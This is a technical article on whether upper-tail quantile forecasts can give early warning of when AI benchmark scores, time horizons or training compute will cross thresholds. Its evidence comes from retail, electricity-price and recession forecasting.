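# Quantile forecasts of AI progress as early warning: can upper-tail estimates time threshold crossings?

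## What a quantile forecast says about when a threshold will be crossed

A quantile forecast gives a value that some future quantity should stay at or below with a stated probability, while an ordinary forecast gives a single expected value. A shop that expects to sell 100 coats next week and stocks 100 will run short roughly half the time. If the owner will accept running short one week in ten, the number to stock is the 90% quantile of demand, perhaps 140. Economists worked out how to fit such quantiles to data in the 1970s, and forecasters of retail demand and electricity prices now compute them for many future dates at once. The same arithmetic applies to measures of AI progress, such as test scores or the computation spent on training, though there the question is less how high a measure will go than when it will cross a threshold.

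Securing a model against theft, hiring evaluators or drafting a rule takes months, so a developer or regulator who waits for the crossing will act too late. Planning around the median date is also risky, because the crossing has an even chance of coming sooner. The more useful date is the one by which the crossing has a small chance of having happened, say 10%. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2024) defined levels of dangerous ability, called Critical Capability Levels, and planned "early warning evaluations" frequent enough to give notice before a model reaches one. In an update, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it applies safety and security measures before models reach those levels. Evaluations show how close a current model is to a level, but estimating when a model will reach it requires a forecast.

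### Quantiles, coverage and calibration

F(z) is the probability that an outcome is at or below z. *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (Kan, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines the τ-quantile as the smallest z at which F(z) reaches τ. The median is the 0.5-quantile, and the outcome has a 10% chance of being above the 0.9-quantile, or 90% quantile. An outcome above the forecast quantile is called an exceedance. The 90% line is the curve that joins the 90% quantiles for successive future dates. A tail quantile is one near the edge of the distribution, which for early warning usually means the 90% quantile or higher.

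Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall at or below a forecast quantile, or inside a forecast interval. If a forecaster issues a hundred 90% quantiles and 78 outcomes fall at or below their forecast quantiles, coverage is 78%. Forecasts are calibrated when coverage equals the stated probability over many forecasts. One outcome is weak evidence about calibration, since outcomes should exceed even a perfect 90% quantile one time in ten.

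Coverage alone is also a weak standard. A forecaster asked for 90th percentiles could answer "a million" nine times and "minus a million" the tenth, whatever the subject, and have perfect 90% coverage with answers that carry no information. A good upper-tail forecast should also be as low as its stated probability allows.

### Pinball loss and quantile regression

Squared error, the usual measure of a forecast's mistakes, has its minimum at the average. Pinball loss has its minimum at a chosen quantile. For an outcome y and a forecast q it is

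L(y, q) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise.

With τ = 0.9, the loss is 9 when the outcome is ten points above the forecast and 1 when it is ten points below. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction.

An example with ten test scores shows why minimizing this lopsided penalty gives a quantile. The scores are 40, 44, 47, 50, 52, 55, 58, 61, 66 and 80, and their average is 55.3. Here is the total pinball loss at τ = 0.9 for several values of q.

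| q | Scores above q | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 4 | 44.7 |
| 61 | 2 | 29.7 |
| 66 | 1 | 24.7 |
| 73 | 1 | 24.7 |
| 80 | 0 | 24.7 |
| 90 | 0 | 34.7 |

Raising q by one point reduces the loss by 0.9 for each score still above q and increases it by 0.1 for each score at or below q. With four scores above and six below, the reductions total 3.6 and the increases 0.6, so q should rise. With one above and nine below, both total 0.9, so the loss stops falling and q is at the 90% quantile. The general proof works the same way. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) shows that the derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is F(q) − τ, which is zero exactly where a share τ of the distribution lies at or below q.

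The table also has no single minimum, which should worry anyone with a short series. Every value from 66 to 80 fits the ten scores equally well, and statisticians take the smallest only by convention. With nine scores or fewer, the best-fitting value is the highest score observed. Koenker stresses that quantiles are local, meaning that observations on one side of a quantile can move without changing it, provided none cross over. This protects a median against freak values. For a tail quantile, it means that most of the data affect the estimate only through the number of observations, while the values of the few highest points determine the rest.

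Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended the idea from a single list of numbers to a line. Linear quantile regression assumes that the τ-quantile of y changes with an input x, such as the date or the logarithm of training compute, as

q(x) = a + bx,

and it picks the a and b with the smallest total pinball loss over the data. Each τ gets its own a and b. If the leading scores are rising faster than the middling ones, the 90% line comes out steeper than the median line, which an ordinary regression with a constant spread around it could not show. Nor does the method assume a bell curve, or any other shape, for the errors.

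The 90% quantile of a quantity's logarithm is the logarithm of its 90% quantile. An analyst can therefore fit a straight line to the logarithm of a fast-growing AI series and convert the fitted quantiles back to the original scale without distorting them. Converting averages back in the same way would distort them.

Koenker shows that when the model includes a constant term, the share of the data used for fitting that falls below the line is automatically close to τ. For a straight 90% line fitted to thirty points, two points typically lie on the line and one to three lie above it, however bad the model is. Coverage on the data used for fitting is therefore no evidence that about 90% of later outcomes will fall below the line. Only outcomes that arrive after the fit can test that.

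### Forecasting many months ahead

A recursive forecast repeatedly applies a model that predicts one step ahead. The forecaster predicts next month from the months so far, treats that prediction as data to predict the month after, and so on. A direct forecast predicts the target month in one step. To forecast twelve months ahead, the forecaster fits a model linking each past value to the value twelve months later and applies it to today's value.

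Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011) point out in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* that in a recursive forecast, an error in an early step passes into all the later ones. Once the horizon exceeds the number of past values the model uses, every input is itself a forecast. Direct forecasts avoid this, but fitting each horizon separately can produce what they call a "broken curve", in which the predictions for neighbouring months jump about even though the true path is smooth.

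Direct forecasts also leave less data to estimate from. Thirty monthly values give only eighteen pairs twelve months apart, and only two separate twelve-month spans. Because the pairs overlap, a single surprising month can affect as many as twelve of them. *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2010) describes how this overlap correlates the errors.

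The largest test of recursive against direct forecasts favours recursive ones. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, forecast 170 monthly US economic series 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, using only the data available at each forecast date. Recursive forecasts usually had smaller squared errors, by a modest margin that grew with the horizon. For wages, prices and money, however, direct forecasts beat recursive ones that used only a few past values. The working-paper version of Pesaran and colleagues' study, *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, finds that recursive forecasts generally do better in small samples and at long horizons, where estimation is the main difficulty, and that direct forecasts can do better when the one-step model is wrong.

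Green, Day and colleagues (2025) prove in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* that, for a simple linear model two steps ahead, recursive and direct strategies can express exactly the same forecasts, so neither has a built-in bias relative to the other. With nonlinear models, either strategy can be the more biased one. These results complicate the textbook account, in which recursion has more bias and less variance. In their simulations, heavy measurement noise favoured direct forecasts, which may matter when forecasting test scores.

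All of that evidence concerns forecasts of the average. Tail quantiles add another difficulty, because the quantile for a year depends on how the monthly surprises are related. Suppose a score's monthly gains are normally distributed, with a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 2. The 90% quantile of one month's gain is about 5.6 points, and adding twelve of these gives a yearly gain of about 67. If the monthly surprises are independent, they partly cancel, and the true 90% quantile for the year is only about 45. If one lasting cause drives every month, so that a fast January means an equally fast December, the true quantile is about 67.

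A recursive forecaster has to simulate thousands of possible paths and take percentiles of where they end, because it cannot feed its quantile forecasts back in as inputs. The spread of those paths depends heavily on how one month's surprise is assumed to carry over into the next. A direct fit needs no such assumption, because it works on the twelve-month gains themselves.

*A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (Wen, Torkkola and colleagues, 2017) applies direct multi-horizon forecasting to this kind of problem at Amazon. A single neural network outputs every chosen quantile for every future date, and training minimises the pinball loss summed over all of them. Because the horizons share most of the network, the forecasts are more consistent with each other than separate fits would be. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık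 and colleagues, 2019) does the same with a later design and gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at each step. Both systems draw on many related series, which a lone AI benchmark with a few dozen points lacks. For such a benchmark, the small sample favours recursion but the need for tail quantiles favours direct fitting, and I know of no result that settles which is better.

### From levels to dates

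A record series is the best result achieved so far, which can rise but never fall. Let Y_t be its value at time t, c a threshold, and T the crossing time, the first date on which the series reaches c. If the record stands at or above c at time t, the crossing has happened by then. If the crossing has happened by t, the record is still at or above c, because it cannot fall back. The two events are the same, so their probabilities are equal:

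P(T ≤ t) = P(Y_t ≥ c).

Engineers use this identity for assets whose condition only gets worse. Chen and Yuan (2025), in *Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration*, use it to derive the distribution of a bridge's failure date from its predicted condition.

On the date when the 90% line reaches the threshold c, the record has a 90% chance of being below c and a 10% chance of being at or above it (ignoring ties). By the identity, there is a 10% chance that the crossing has happened by then, so this date is the 10% quantile of the crossing time. In general, the date when the τ line reaches c is the 1 − τ quantile of the crossing time, so higher quantiles of the level correspond to earlier quantiles of the date.

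Suppose a forecaster gives these values for a benchmark record, and the threshold is 70.

| Months from now | Median | 90% line |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 55 |
| 12 | 55 | 72 |
| 18 | 70 | 85 |

The 90% line rises from 55 at month 6 to 72 at month 12. Linear interpolation puts its crossing of 70 at 6 + 6 × 15/17, or about 11.3 months. The median reaches 70 at month 18, so the forecast gives a 10% chance of crossing within about 11.3 months and a 50% chance within 18. If preparations take six months, someone who will tolerate a 10% risk of being late has to start them within a little over five months. Whether 10% is the right risk to tolerate depends on the downsides of acting early, which the forecast doesn't measure.

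An error in the line's height shifts the date by the size of the error divided by the line's slope. Here the 90% line rises 2.8 points a month, so placing it five points too low makes the warning about 1.8 months late. Where the line is nearly flat, as it is when a test score approaches its maximum, the same error could make the warning a year late. Coverage errors change the probability attached to the date. If outcomes exceed the 90% line 20% of the time at the horizon where it meets the threshold, the "10% date" is really a 20% date. Good coverage averaged over all horizons doesn't prevent this, because only coverage at that horizon matters.

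The chance that a record series crosses a threshold by month 12 depends only on the distribution at month 12, because a record never falls. Kan and colleagues object that direct forecasts give separate quantiles for each date and ignore how the dates depend on each other, so nobody can reconstruct a plausible path from them. That objection doesn't affect this calculation, which doesn't require a path.

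### Where the link fails

Three kinds of data series on AI progress have thresholds of practical interest. Benchmark scores are results on a fixed set of test questions, usually given as percentages, so they level off near 100. Time horizons, from the evaluation organisation METR, measure how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. They have no ceiling, and analysts usually plot them on a logarithmic scale. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, and the law already sets a threshold for it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that the code's safety and security chapter is aimed at models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The article adds that this figure may change, but a forecast of crossing dates assumes a fixed threshold.

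The identity holds for the best value so far, but not for a series of latest values, which can cross a threshold and drop back. If such a series wanders with no trend, the chance that it has crossed by time t is exactly twice the chance that it is above the threshold at time t (Singpurwalla, 2006, *On competing risk and degradation processes*). Once it touches the threshold, it is as likely to end up below it as above, so checking only the value at time t misses half of the crossings. If the series has a 10% chance of being above the threshold on a given date, it therefore has a 20% chance of having crossed by then. An upward trend brings the factor of two closer to one. Forecasting the running maximum avoids the error, because the maximum crosses the threshold at the same moment the series first does.

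Taking the maximum of noisy scores also tends to overstate the record, because the highest score is often partly luck. Suppose ten models all have a true score of 66 and each measurement has a standard error of 3. Each model has about a 9% chance of scoring 70 or more, and the chance that at least one does is about 60%. If one does, the identity still holds for the published record, but that record has crossed 70 when no model's true score has. More testing makes such false crossings more likely unless someone retests the leading models.

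Unreleased models, by contrast, can make the actual crossing earlier than the forecast date. Public records date a crossing from publication, but the developer may have had the model for months by then. If that lag is three months, the 10% date in the example moves from 11.3 months to 8.3. A developer can avoid this problem by tracking its internal models, but a regulator that relies on public scores cannot.

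### Lines that cross or fall

Forecasters usually fit each quantile separately, so the 90% line can fall below the 80% line. The forecast is then inconsistent, a fault that statisticians call quantile crossing. If the quantiles are straight lines, they will almost inevitably cross somewhere. For example, after three years, a median that starts at 25 and rises 2.5 points a month will overtake a 90% line that starts at 43 and rises 2 points a month. Long-range forecasts extend that far. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) distinguishes two causes. The true curves may be in order while sampling error puts the estimates out of order, or the model may have the wrong shape, in which case more data will not help.

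They fix crossed quantiles by sorting the estimates. If the fits for month 12 put the 80% quantile at 68 and the 90% quantile at 66, sorting swaps the two values. They prove that the sorted curve is closer than the original to the true curve, and the result holds for any curve that should be increasing.

That includes a 90% line over time, because the quantiles of a record series cannot fall either. Suppose separate fits put the 90% line at 55, 72 and 69 after 6, 12 and 18 months. Sorting these values gives 55, 69 and 72, and the line crosses a threshold of 70 after 14 months. Averaging the two values that are out of order (isotonization) gives 55, 70.5 and 70.5, and the line crosses after 11.8 months. Carrying the highest value forward gives 55, 72 and 72, and the line crosses after 11.3 months.

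Chernozhukov and colleagues prefer sorting for steep curves and found it did better than isotonization in a numerical example. Their guarantee covers the curve as a whole, but an early-warning date depends on one point of it. Sorting lowered the line at month 12, which delayed the warning by nearly three months. Someone more afraid of a late warning than a false one has reason to carry the highest value forward, though no reordering can correct the forecast if every line is too low.

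### Structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series, such as a faster growth rate. After a break, unlike after a run of luck, the series does not drift back to its old course. A break can also change the spread without changing the trend. Marcellino and colleagues split part of their analysis around the start of 1983 because many US economic series had become less volatile around then. A 90% line fitted to the earlier years would have been too high afterwards.

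For early warning, the dangerous kind of break in the trend is an acceleration. The median in the worked example starts at 25 and gains 2.5 points a month. Suppose that growth rises to 4 points a month from today, a change the forecaster does not know about and could not have detected in the data so far. After a year the median outcome is 73, just above the original forecast's 90% line at 72. The median outcome reaches 70 after 11.25 months, almost exactly the date by which the forecast gave a 10% chance of crossing. The actual chance of crossing by then is about 50%.

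Direct forecasts are slow to recover from such a break. A twelve-month model needs pairs of values a year apart, so it has no pair entirely from after the break until a year later, when the threshold in the example has already been crossed. A one-step model has its first such pair after a month, but one month's gain is seldom enough to tell a break from noise.

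## Retail demand and electricity prices: the method with plentiful data

Retailers and electricity traders can refit a quantile forecast every week or every day and soon check it against thousands of outcomes. If upper quantiles are unreliable even with this much data, they are unlikely to do better on a short AI series. Where they do work, the reason matters, because an AI series may lack the conditions that made them work. This section starts with the multi-horizon quantile recurrent forecaster (MQ-RNN), which Wen and colleagues built at Amazon, because later systems in both industries follow its design.

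### From a sales history to 156 quantiles

MQ-RNN has an encoder, which summarizes the history of a series, and a decoder, which turns the summary into forecasts. The encoder is a recurrent network that works through a product's history one week at a time. Its inputs include sales, promotions and fixed facts such as the product's place in the catalogue. At each week, it uses the new inputs to update a list of numbers carried over from the week before, called the hidden state. The hidden state at the forecast date is the summary that the decoder uses.

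The decoder first uses a small network to combine the hidden state with what the retailer already knows about the coming year, such as holidays and planned promotions. This network produces a summary for each future week and another shared by all weeks. A second small network, with the same weights for every week, combines the shared summary with a week's own summary and known events, and outputs all the chosen quantiles for that week. A forecast can therefore jump in a week with a promotion and drop back in the next. In the Amazon application, the decoder produced the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for each of the next 52 weeks without using any of these forecasts as inputs.

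Training minimises the pinball loss summed over everything at once:

Σ_t Σ_q Σ_k L_q(y_{t+k}, ŷ_{t+k}^{(q)}),

where t runs over forecast dates, q over quantiles and k over the number of weeks ahead.

Wen and colleagues call the sum over t forking sequences. They attach a copy of the decoder to every week of the history, whereas the usual practice is to cut each series at a random date and train the network to forecast what came after, which gives one example per cut. The hidden state at week 30 summarises weeks 1 to 30, so a single pass through the series yields a forecast from week 30, another from week 31, and so on. Near the end of the training data, where less than a full year of outcomes remains, they leave out the missing terms.

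A product on sale throughout 2012–2015 gives about 9,400 pairs of forecast date and target week, of which 156 are a full 52 weeks apart. The 30 monthly values in the previous section's example give only 18 pairs a year apart. The pairs for one product overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer independent observations, but Wen and colleagues had about 60,000 products.

### How well it did

The researchers trained the network on data from before 2016 and made forecasts from each of the 52 weeks of 2016. To learn which features mattered, they changed one at a time. In the version with random cuts, the training loss was more erratic and stopped improving earlier. A version that assumed a log-normal distribution, instead of fitting the quantiles directly, gave 80% intervals that were almost twice as wide on average. The full design was the most accurate overall, and both versions that fitted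 quantiles directly did especially well at the 90% quantile. The researchers were surprised that a recursive version had no disadvantage at long horizons, although its forecasts were usually flat.

The test gave about 160 million comparisons between a 90% quantile and an outcome (60,000 products, 52 forecast dates and 52 horizons), so chance in individual sales hardly affects the measured coverage. But Wen and colleagues pooled all the dates and horizons into one calibration figure for each quantile. A 90% quantile with 94% coverage a month ahead and 86% coverage a year ahead could therefore appear perfectly calibrated. All the outcomes also came from 2016 and 2017. A shock to the whole economy would have affected thousands of products together, so the large number of products gives little evidence of how accurate the forecasts would have been during one.

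Wen and colleagues also applied MQ-RNN to data from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014). Entrants had to forecast 99 percentiles of electricity prices and loads on twelve forecast dates. MQ-RNN's average pinball loss was 2.63 for prices over the next 24 hours, compared with the winner's 2.72, and 7.43 for loads over the next month, compared with the winner's 7.45. It would have won both tracks, but Wen and colleagues tested it after the competition, when the winning scores were public.

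A forecast can score well on average over 99 percentiles and still have a poor 90% line. For this competition the network produced only the 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% quantiles, and straight-line interpolation filled in the rest. This put the 90% quantile five-eighths of the way from the 75% quantile to the 99% quantile. If the true distribution is a bell curve, that point is actually close to the 96% quantile. The error is on the cautious side and has little effect on the average score, but a warning date read from that line would come too early for its stated probability.

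### Later networks and the missing upper tail

Amazon's later work kept the design and used more data. Yang, Eisenach and Madeka (2022), in *MQRetNN*, forecast weekly demand for more than two million products, using the encoded histories of other products in each forecast. This reduced pinball loss on the 10,000 best-selling products by 3.2% at the median and 2.2% at the 90% quantile, and overall loss on the full set by about 1%. Even with this much data, they forecast nothing above the 90% quantile, because the retailer's planning systems needed only particular quantiles.

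*Forking-Sequences* (Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) explains why training from every past date helps. A network improves by repeatedly estimating, from a small batch of examples, which change in its weights would reduce the loss. If the estimates from different forecast dates are correlated only when the dates are close together, the variance of their average falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of dates. A larger batch would have the same effect but take more computing, so forking sequences are a way to get more out of the same data.

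They then compared forking with the usual cuts on 16 datasets from public forecasting competitions. They scored the forecasts with a scaled form of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in practice averages the pinball loss over many quantiles. The median improvement was nearly 50% for recurrent networks, 25% for transformers and 6% for state-space models, a newer type of sequence network.

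Forking also produces several forecasts for the same target date, made from successive starting dates. Averaging these reduced unnecessary revisions by 10–13% while maintaining accuracy. This stability helps a planner who orders stock, but it can delay a warning after a structural break, because forecasts from before the break pull the average back towards the old trend.

Pretrained forecasters seem better suited to a lone AI series. Their developers train one network on many unrelated series, and users apply it to a new series without fitting anything. *TinyCast* (Steinhauser, 2026) lists TiRex-2, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 as the leading single models on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks from seven domains. Steinhauser's own model is far smaller, with 146,505 parameters, and can run on an embedded chip.

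TinyCast outputs only the nine deciles, from 10% to 90%, and so do the networks that Potosnak and colleagues trained. Evaluations are often limited to the same range. *FETS Benchmark* (2026), which compares pretrained models on energy data, measures calibration on the interval from the 10% to the 90% quantile. Getting a 95% or 97.5% quantile from a model that outputs only deciles requires extrapolation, and the benchmark results don't measure how well that works.

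The choice of extrapolation matters a lot. Suppose a model puts the 80% quantile of a test score at 60 and the 90% quantile at 65. These three ways to continue the curve all match both values exactly.

| Assumed shape of the upper tail | 95% quantile | 97.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 69 | 73 |
| Each halving of the remaining probability adds 5 points | 70 | 75 |
| Each halving adds about 41% more points than the one before | 72 | 82 |

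The 97.5% quantile could be anywhere from 73 to 82. The upper line in the previous section's example rose by 2.8 points a month, so a nine-point difference moves the warning by more than three months. A few dozen observations are too few to determine which shape is right.

Long horizons add another difficulty because TinyCast forecasts 48 steps at a time, then treats its median forecasts for those steps as data for the next 48. Its later quantiles therefore assume that the earlier steps matched their median forecasts. Steinhauser trained the model on such sequences, which may teach it to widen the later forecasts, but the calculation doesn't directly include possible deviations from the median in the first 48 steps.

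With enough outcomes, forecasters can check much more extreme quantiles. Entrants in the 2020 M5 Uncertainty competition forecast nine quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%, for 42,840 series of Walmart sales over 28 days. In a single series, sales should exceed a correct 99.5% forecast an average of 0.14 times in 28 days, so one series can hardly test that forecast. All the series together have 1.2 million outcomes, about 6,000 of which should exceed correct 99.5% forecasts. Many of the series are totals of others, so the effective number of outcomes is smaller, but it is still large enough to reveal a badly placed quantile.

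### Averaging forecasts of electricity prices

In most European electricity markets, an auction sets the price for every hour of the next day. Analysts who forecast those prices often use quantile regression averaging, a method that the top two teams in the GEFCom2014 price track used in some form. It starts with several ordinary forecasts p₁, …, pₙ of the same price, each a single number. The analyst collects past forecasts and the prices that followed, and fits

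q_τ = b₀ + b₁p₁ + … + bₙpₙ

by minimising the pinball loss at τ. Tomorrow's forecasts go into the fitted equation, and the result is tomorrow's τ-quantile. The component models do the forecasting, while the regression measures how far prices have tended to end up above or below their forecasts.

In *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024) used four versions of one model, fitted to between 56 and 1,456 days of data. They found that using the average of the four forecasts as the only input to the regression was more accurate than giving each forecast its own weight.

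Adding weights is especially harmful in the tails. Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, combined 25 neural-network forecasts of German prices, using the latest 364 days to fit the weights for each hour. Only three or four of 364 prices should lie above a 99% line, which is little evidence for choosing 25 weights. Requiring every weight to be zero or positive, so that a higher forecast could never lower a quantile, cut the pinball loss by 28% for the bounds of the 98% interval but by only 9% for those of the 80% interval. A year of daily data was enough to fit the model without this constraint tolerably near the centre, but not in the tail.

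Coverage has been mediocre even without an energy crisis. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that quantile regression averaging often gives intervals that are too narrow. In one study of Nordic prices from 2013, its 90% intervals covered 80.9% of outcomes. *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023) tested coverage separately at different times of the day in Australia's market. Quantile regression averaging passed in 27% of cases on average, and every type of model covered too few outcomes.

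### Coverage through the European price crisis

European gas and electricity prices rose steeply in the second half of 2021, as demand recovered from the pandemic and Russia's Gazprom reduced its deliveries. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) places breaks in the accuracy of electricity-price forecasts between July and November of that year. Prices rose and became more volatile at the same time, and both changes make upper-quantile forecasts more likely to be too low.

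Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, tested five kinds of quantile model on prices from 2020 and 2021. They refitted the models as new prices arrived and tried training windows from 90 days to four years. Two of the five reached their target coverage before September 2021, but none did afterward. Refitting widened the intervals, but not fast enough to keep up with prices. Correcting each model for its recent errors, then averaging the models with weights that changed daily, brought coverage much closer to target. The test ended in December 2021, so it doesn't show how long a full recovery would have taken.

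Figures for a longer period come from the gas market, which drives much of the price of electricity. In *Interval Forecasts for Gas Prices in the Face of Structural Breaks*, Schlueter, Pappert and Neumann (2024) made short-term forecasts of Dutch gas prices and refitted their neural networks every ten days. These are the shares of outcomes that fell inside the 90% intervals of five of their seven models.

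| Model | June 2021 – January 2022 | October 2022 – January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-series model with changing volatility | 83.6% | 88.3% |
| Copula model | 58.2% | 83.3% |
| Simple neural network | 83.6% | 88.5% |
| Convolutional network | 63.0% | 89.5% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 27.4% | 89.5% |

The networks in this table all used pinball loss. The two other networks, not shown in the table, used a loss based directly on coverage and width, and they covered 91% and 88% of outcomes during the shock. One of them had much wider intervals than most models, and those intervals nearly tripled in width after the shock.

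The recurrent network, of the same family as MQ-RNN's encoder, did worst by far because its intervals were in the wrong place. They were slightly wider on average than those of the time-series model, which covered three times as many outcomes. The network's pinball loss at the 95% quantile was almost nine times its loss at the 5% quantile, which means that prices outside the intervals were mostly above them. The network was refitted about sixteen times during the 165 trading days of the shock period, but this did not correct its forecasts in time. Schlueter and colleagues suspect that their few thousand daily prices were too few for such a model, while the time-series model has only a handful of parameters to re-estimate. A benchmark series with thirty points has about a hundredth as much data.

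By late October 2022, most of the models again covered close to 90% of outcomes. The study reports no coverage for the nine months in between, and the market had calmed down by then, which makes any interval easier to get right. It is therefore unclear how much of the recovery came from retraining. The study concludes that the intervals after the shock were too wide, but only one of the seven models covered more than 90% of outcomes in that period.

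Forecast scores for German electricity prices suggest that the method with the better record in the tails can quickly become the worse one. Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron compared quantile regression averaging with a neural network whose design settings they took from tests on data up to 2018. They added up the pinball loss for the ten lowest and ten highest percentiles. From mid-2019 to the end of 2020, the network's loss was 8% lower than that of quantile regression averaging. It was then 52% higher in 2021, 38% higher in 2022 and 25% higher in 2023.

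### Good average coverage, missed price spikes

Forecasts can have good coverage over a whole year but still fail in the hours that matter. Agrawal and O'Sullivan forecast every hourly price in Great Britain's day-ahead auction in 2025, using only information available before each auction. Their models included a recurrent network that follows MQ-RNN's direct multi-horizon design and a quantile regression forest, which takes quantiles of prices from past hours with similar conditions, such as demand and wind. They also combined the two by quantile regression averaging.

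| Model | All hours inside the 90% interval | Hours above £200 inside it | Pinball loss at the 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quantile regression | 82.3% | 8% | 2.06 |
| Recurrent network | 89.5% | 12% | 1.39 |
| Quantile regression forest | 91.7% | 71% | 1.22 |
| Network and forest combined | 89.3% | 65% | 1.15 |

Only 52 of the year's 8,759 hours had prices above £200 per megawatt-hour, and the network's interval included six of those prices. Over the whole year, 4.7% of prices were above the interval's upper bound, its 95% quantile forecast. That is close to the expected 5%, so the forecast was calibrated by the usual test, but it did not rise enough in the hours when a spike was likely.

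Selecting the hours with the highest prices after the fact makes any forecast look worse than it was, because even a perfect upper quantile is most likely to fail in those hours. But the forest's intervals contained the price in 37 of the same 52 hours, and they were only about a tenth wider than the network's on average. The forest also had a lower loss at the 95% quantile over the whole year, a comparison that doesn't depend on selecting hours. The network's failure was therefore at least partly avoidable. Conformal prediction, which shifted the network's bounds by the size of its recent errors, raised coverage of those 52 hours only to 19%, because it applied the same shift to calm and dangerous hours.

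Similar gaps appear with other models and at the other end of the price range. *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) evaluated a model whose 80% interval covered 81% of all outcomes but only 64% of those at very low prices. In the same test, the interval from Chronos-2, one of the leading pretrained forecasters, covered 78% of all outcomes. This is respectable for a general-purpose model, but these results suggest that overall coverage is a poor guide to coverage at extreme prices.

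The forest's advantage would not carry over to AI progress. It can forecast only prices that occurred in its training window, which works when spikes recur. In the French test, the combined forecasts gave more weight to additive models, which can extrapolate, for the upper bounds at high coverage levels. Around October 2021, when prices rose sharply, every model did badly and the weights became roughly equal. Each new benchmark record goes beyond all earlier ones, so a forest fitted to the records could never forecast one. A forest fitted to monthly gains could never forecast a gain larger than the largest so far, so it would miss much of an acceleration.

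### What an AI series lacks

Retail forecasters have thousands of related series, and electricity forecasters have thousands of hours of data from one market. MQ-RNN learns from other products' sales, so it can forecast a product with no sales history. Adding more AI benchmarks helps much less, because there are far fewer of them and developers run the same few models on most of them. One unusually strong model therefore raises many scores at once.

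Retail and electricity data also repeat. Four years of sales contain four Christmases, and a cold, windless evening in January resembles earlier ones. An AI benchmark score rises from near zero to near its maximum only once, so forecasters have no earlier cycle to show what usually happens next. Retailers also know some causes of future demand in advance, such as their own promotions, and electricity traders have forecasts of wind and demand. When Agrawal and O'Sullivan removed the wind forecasts, the pinball loss rose by 19% for the network and 38% for the forest. The nearest equivalents for AI would be developers' training plans and release dates, which outsiders seldom know.

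Finally, outcomes for retail demand and electricity prices arrive every day or every week. An electricity trader whose upper quantile forecast is too low finds out within days, but the French and Dutch models still stayed off target for months. At one new record a month, it would take almost fourteen years to collect 165 outcomes, the number from the gas-price shock. A 90% quantile forecast of a benchmark score a year ahead can first be checked against an outcome twelve months later.

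## Recession and epidemic warnings: tail quantiles in public use

Economic and public-health agencies already use tail quantiles as warnings. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and policy institutions in many countries monitor growth-at-risk, a low quantile of a country's forecast economic growth over the coming quarters. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted quantile forecasts of cases and deaths every week.

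Recession and epidemic forecasting are both closer to AI forecasting than retail forecasting is. A country has only one growth figure a quarter and a recession every several years, so recession forecasters have a short series with very few recessions in it. Epidemic forecasters had new data from every US state each week, but epidemics grow exponentially and change course every few months. An AI series can be short and contain few of the events being forecast, and it can also grow exponentially and change course quickly.

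### How growth-at-risk works

Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Vulnerable Growth*, forecast quantiles of growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) from two inputs. One is current growth, g. The other, f, is an index from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago that combines 105 measures of activity in money, debt and equity markets and the banking system. Positive values mean that financial conditions are tighter than average. The τ-quantile of future growth is

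Q_τ = a_τ + b_τ g + c_τ f,

with separate coefficients for each τ. These are direct forecasts, with one fit for growth over the next quarter and another for growth over the next four.

The working-paper version of *Vulnerable Growth* (2016) uses 172 quarters of data, from the start of 1973 to the end of 2015. Growth-at-risk usually means the 5% quantile. With 171 pairs of neighbouring quarters and three coefficients, a fitted 5% line has only six to eight quarters below it. Bad quarters cluster in recessions, so these come from a handful of episodes.

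The main finding is that the lower quantiles of future growth move a great deal with financial conditions, while the upper quantiles are stable. When conditions tighten, the median falls and the spread widens. Suppose the median forecast falls from 3% to 1%, and the distance from the median to the 5% and 95% quantiles grows from 3 points to 5. The 5% quantile drops from 0% to −4%, but the 95% quantile stays at 6% because the wider spread offsets the lower median. In AI forecasting, the upper tail is the dangerous one. If progress speeds up and becomes less predictable at the same time, the 90% quantile should rise by more than the median, because the wider spread adds to the increase in the median.

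The second step turns the separate quantiles into a smooth distribution. For each quarter, Adrian and colleagues chose the skewed t-distribution that best matched the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles. This distribution has four parameters, which set its location, spread, asymmetry and tail fatness. Fitting four parameters to four quantiles leaves no spare quantile to test whether the shape is right. The choice of shape matters for quantities such as expected shortfall, the average growth in the worst 5% of cases, because the regressions provide no information below the 5% quantile.

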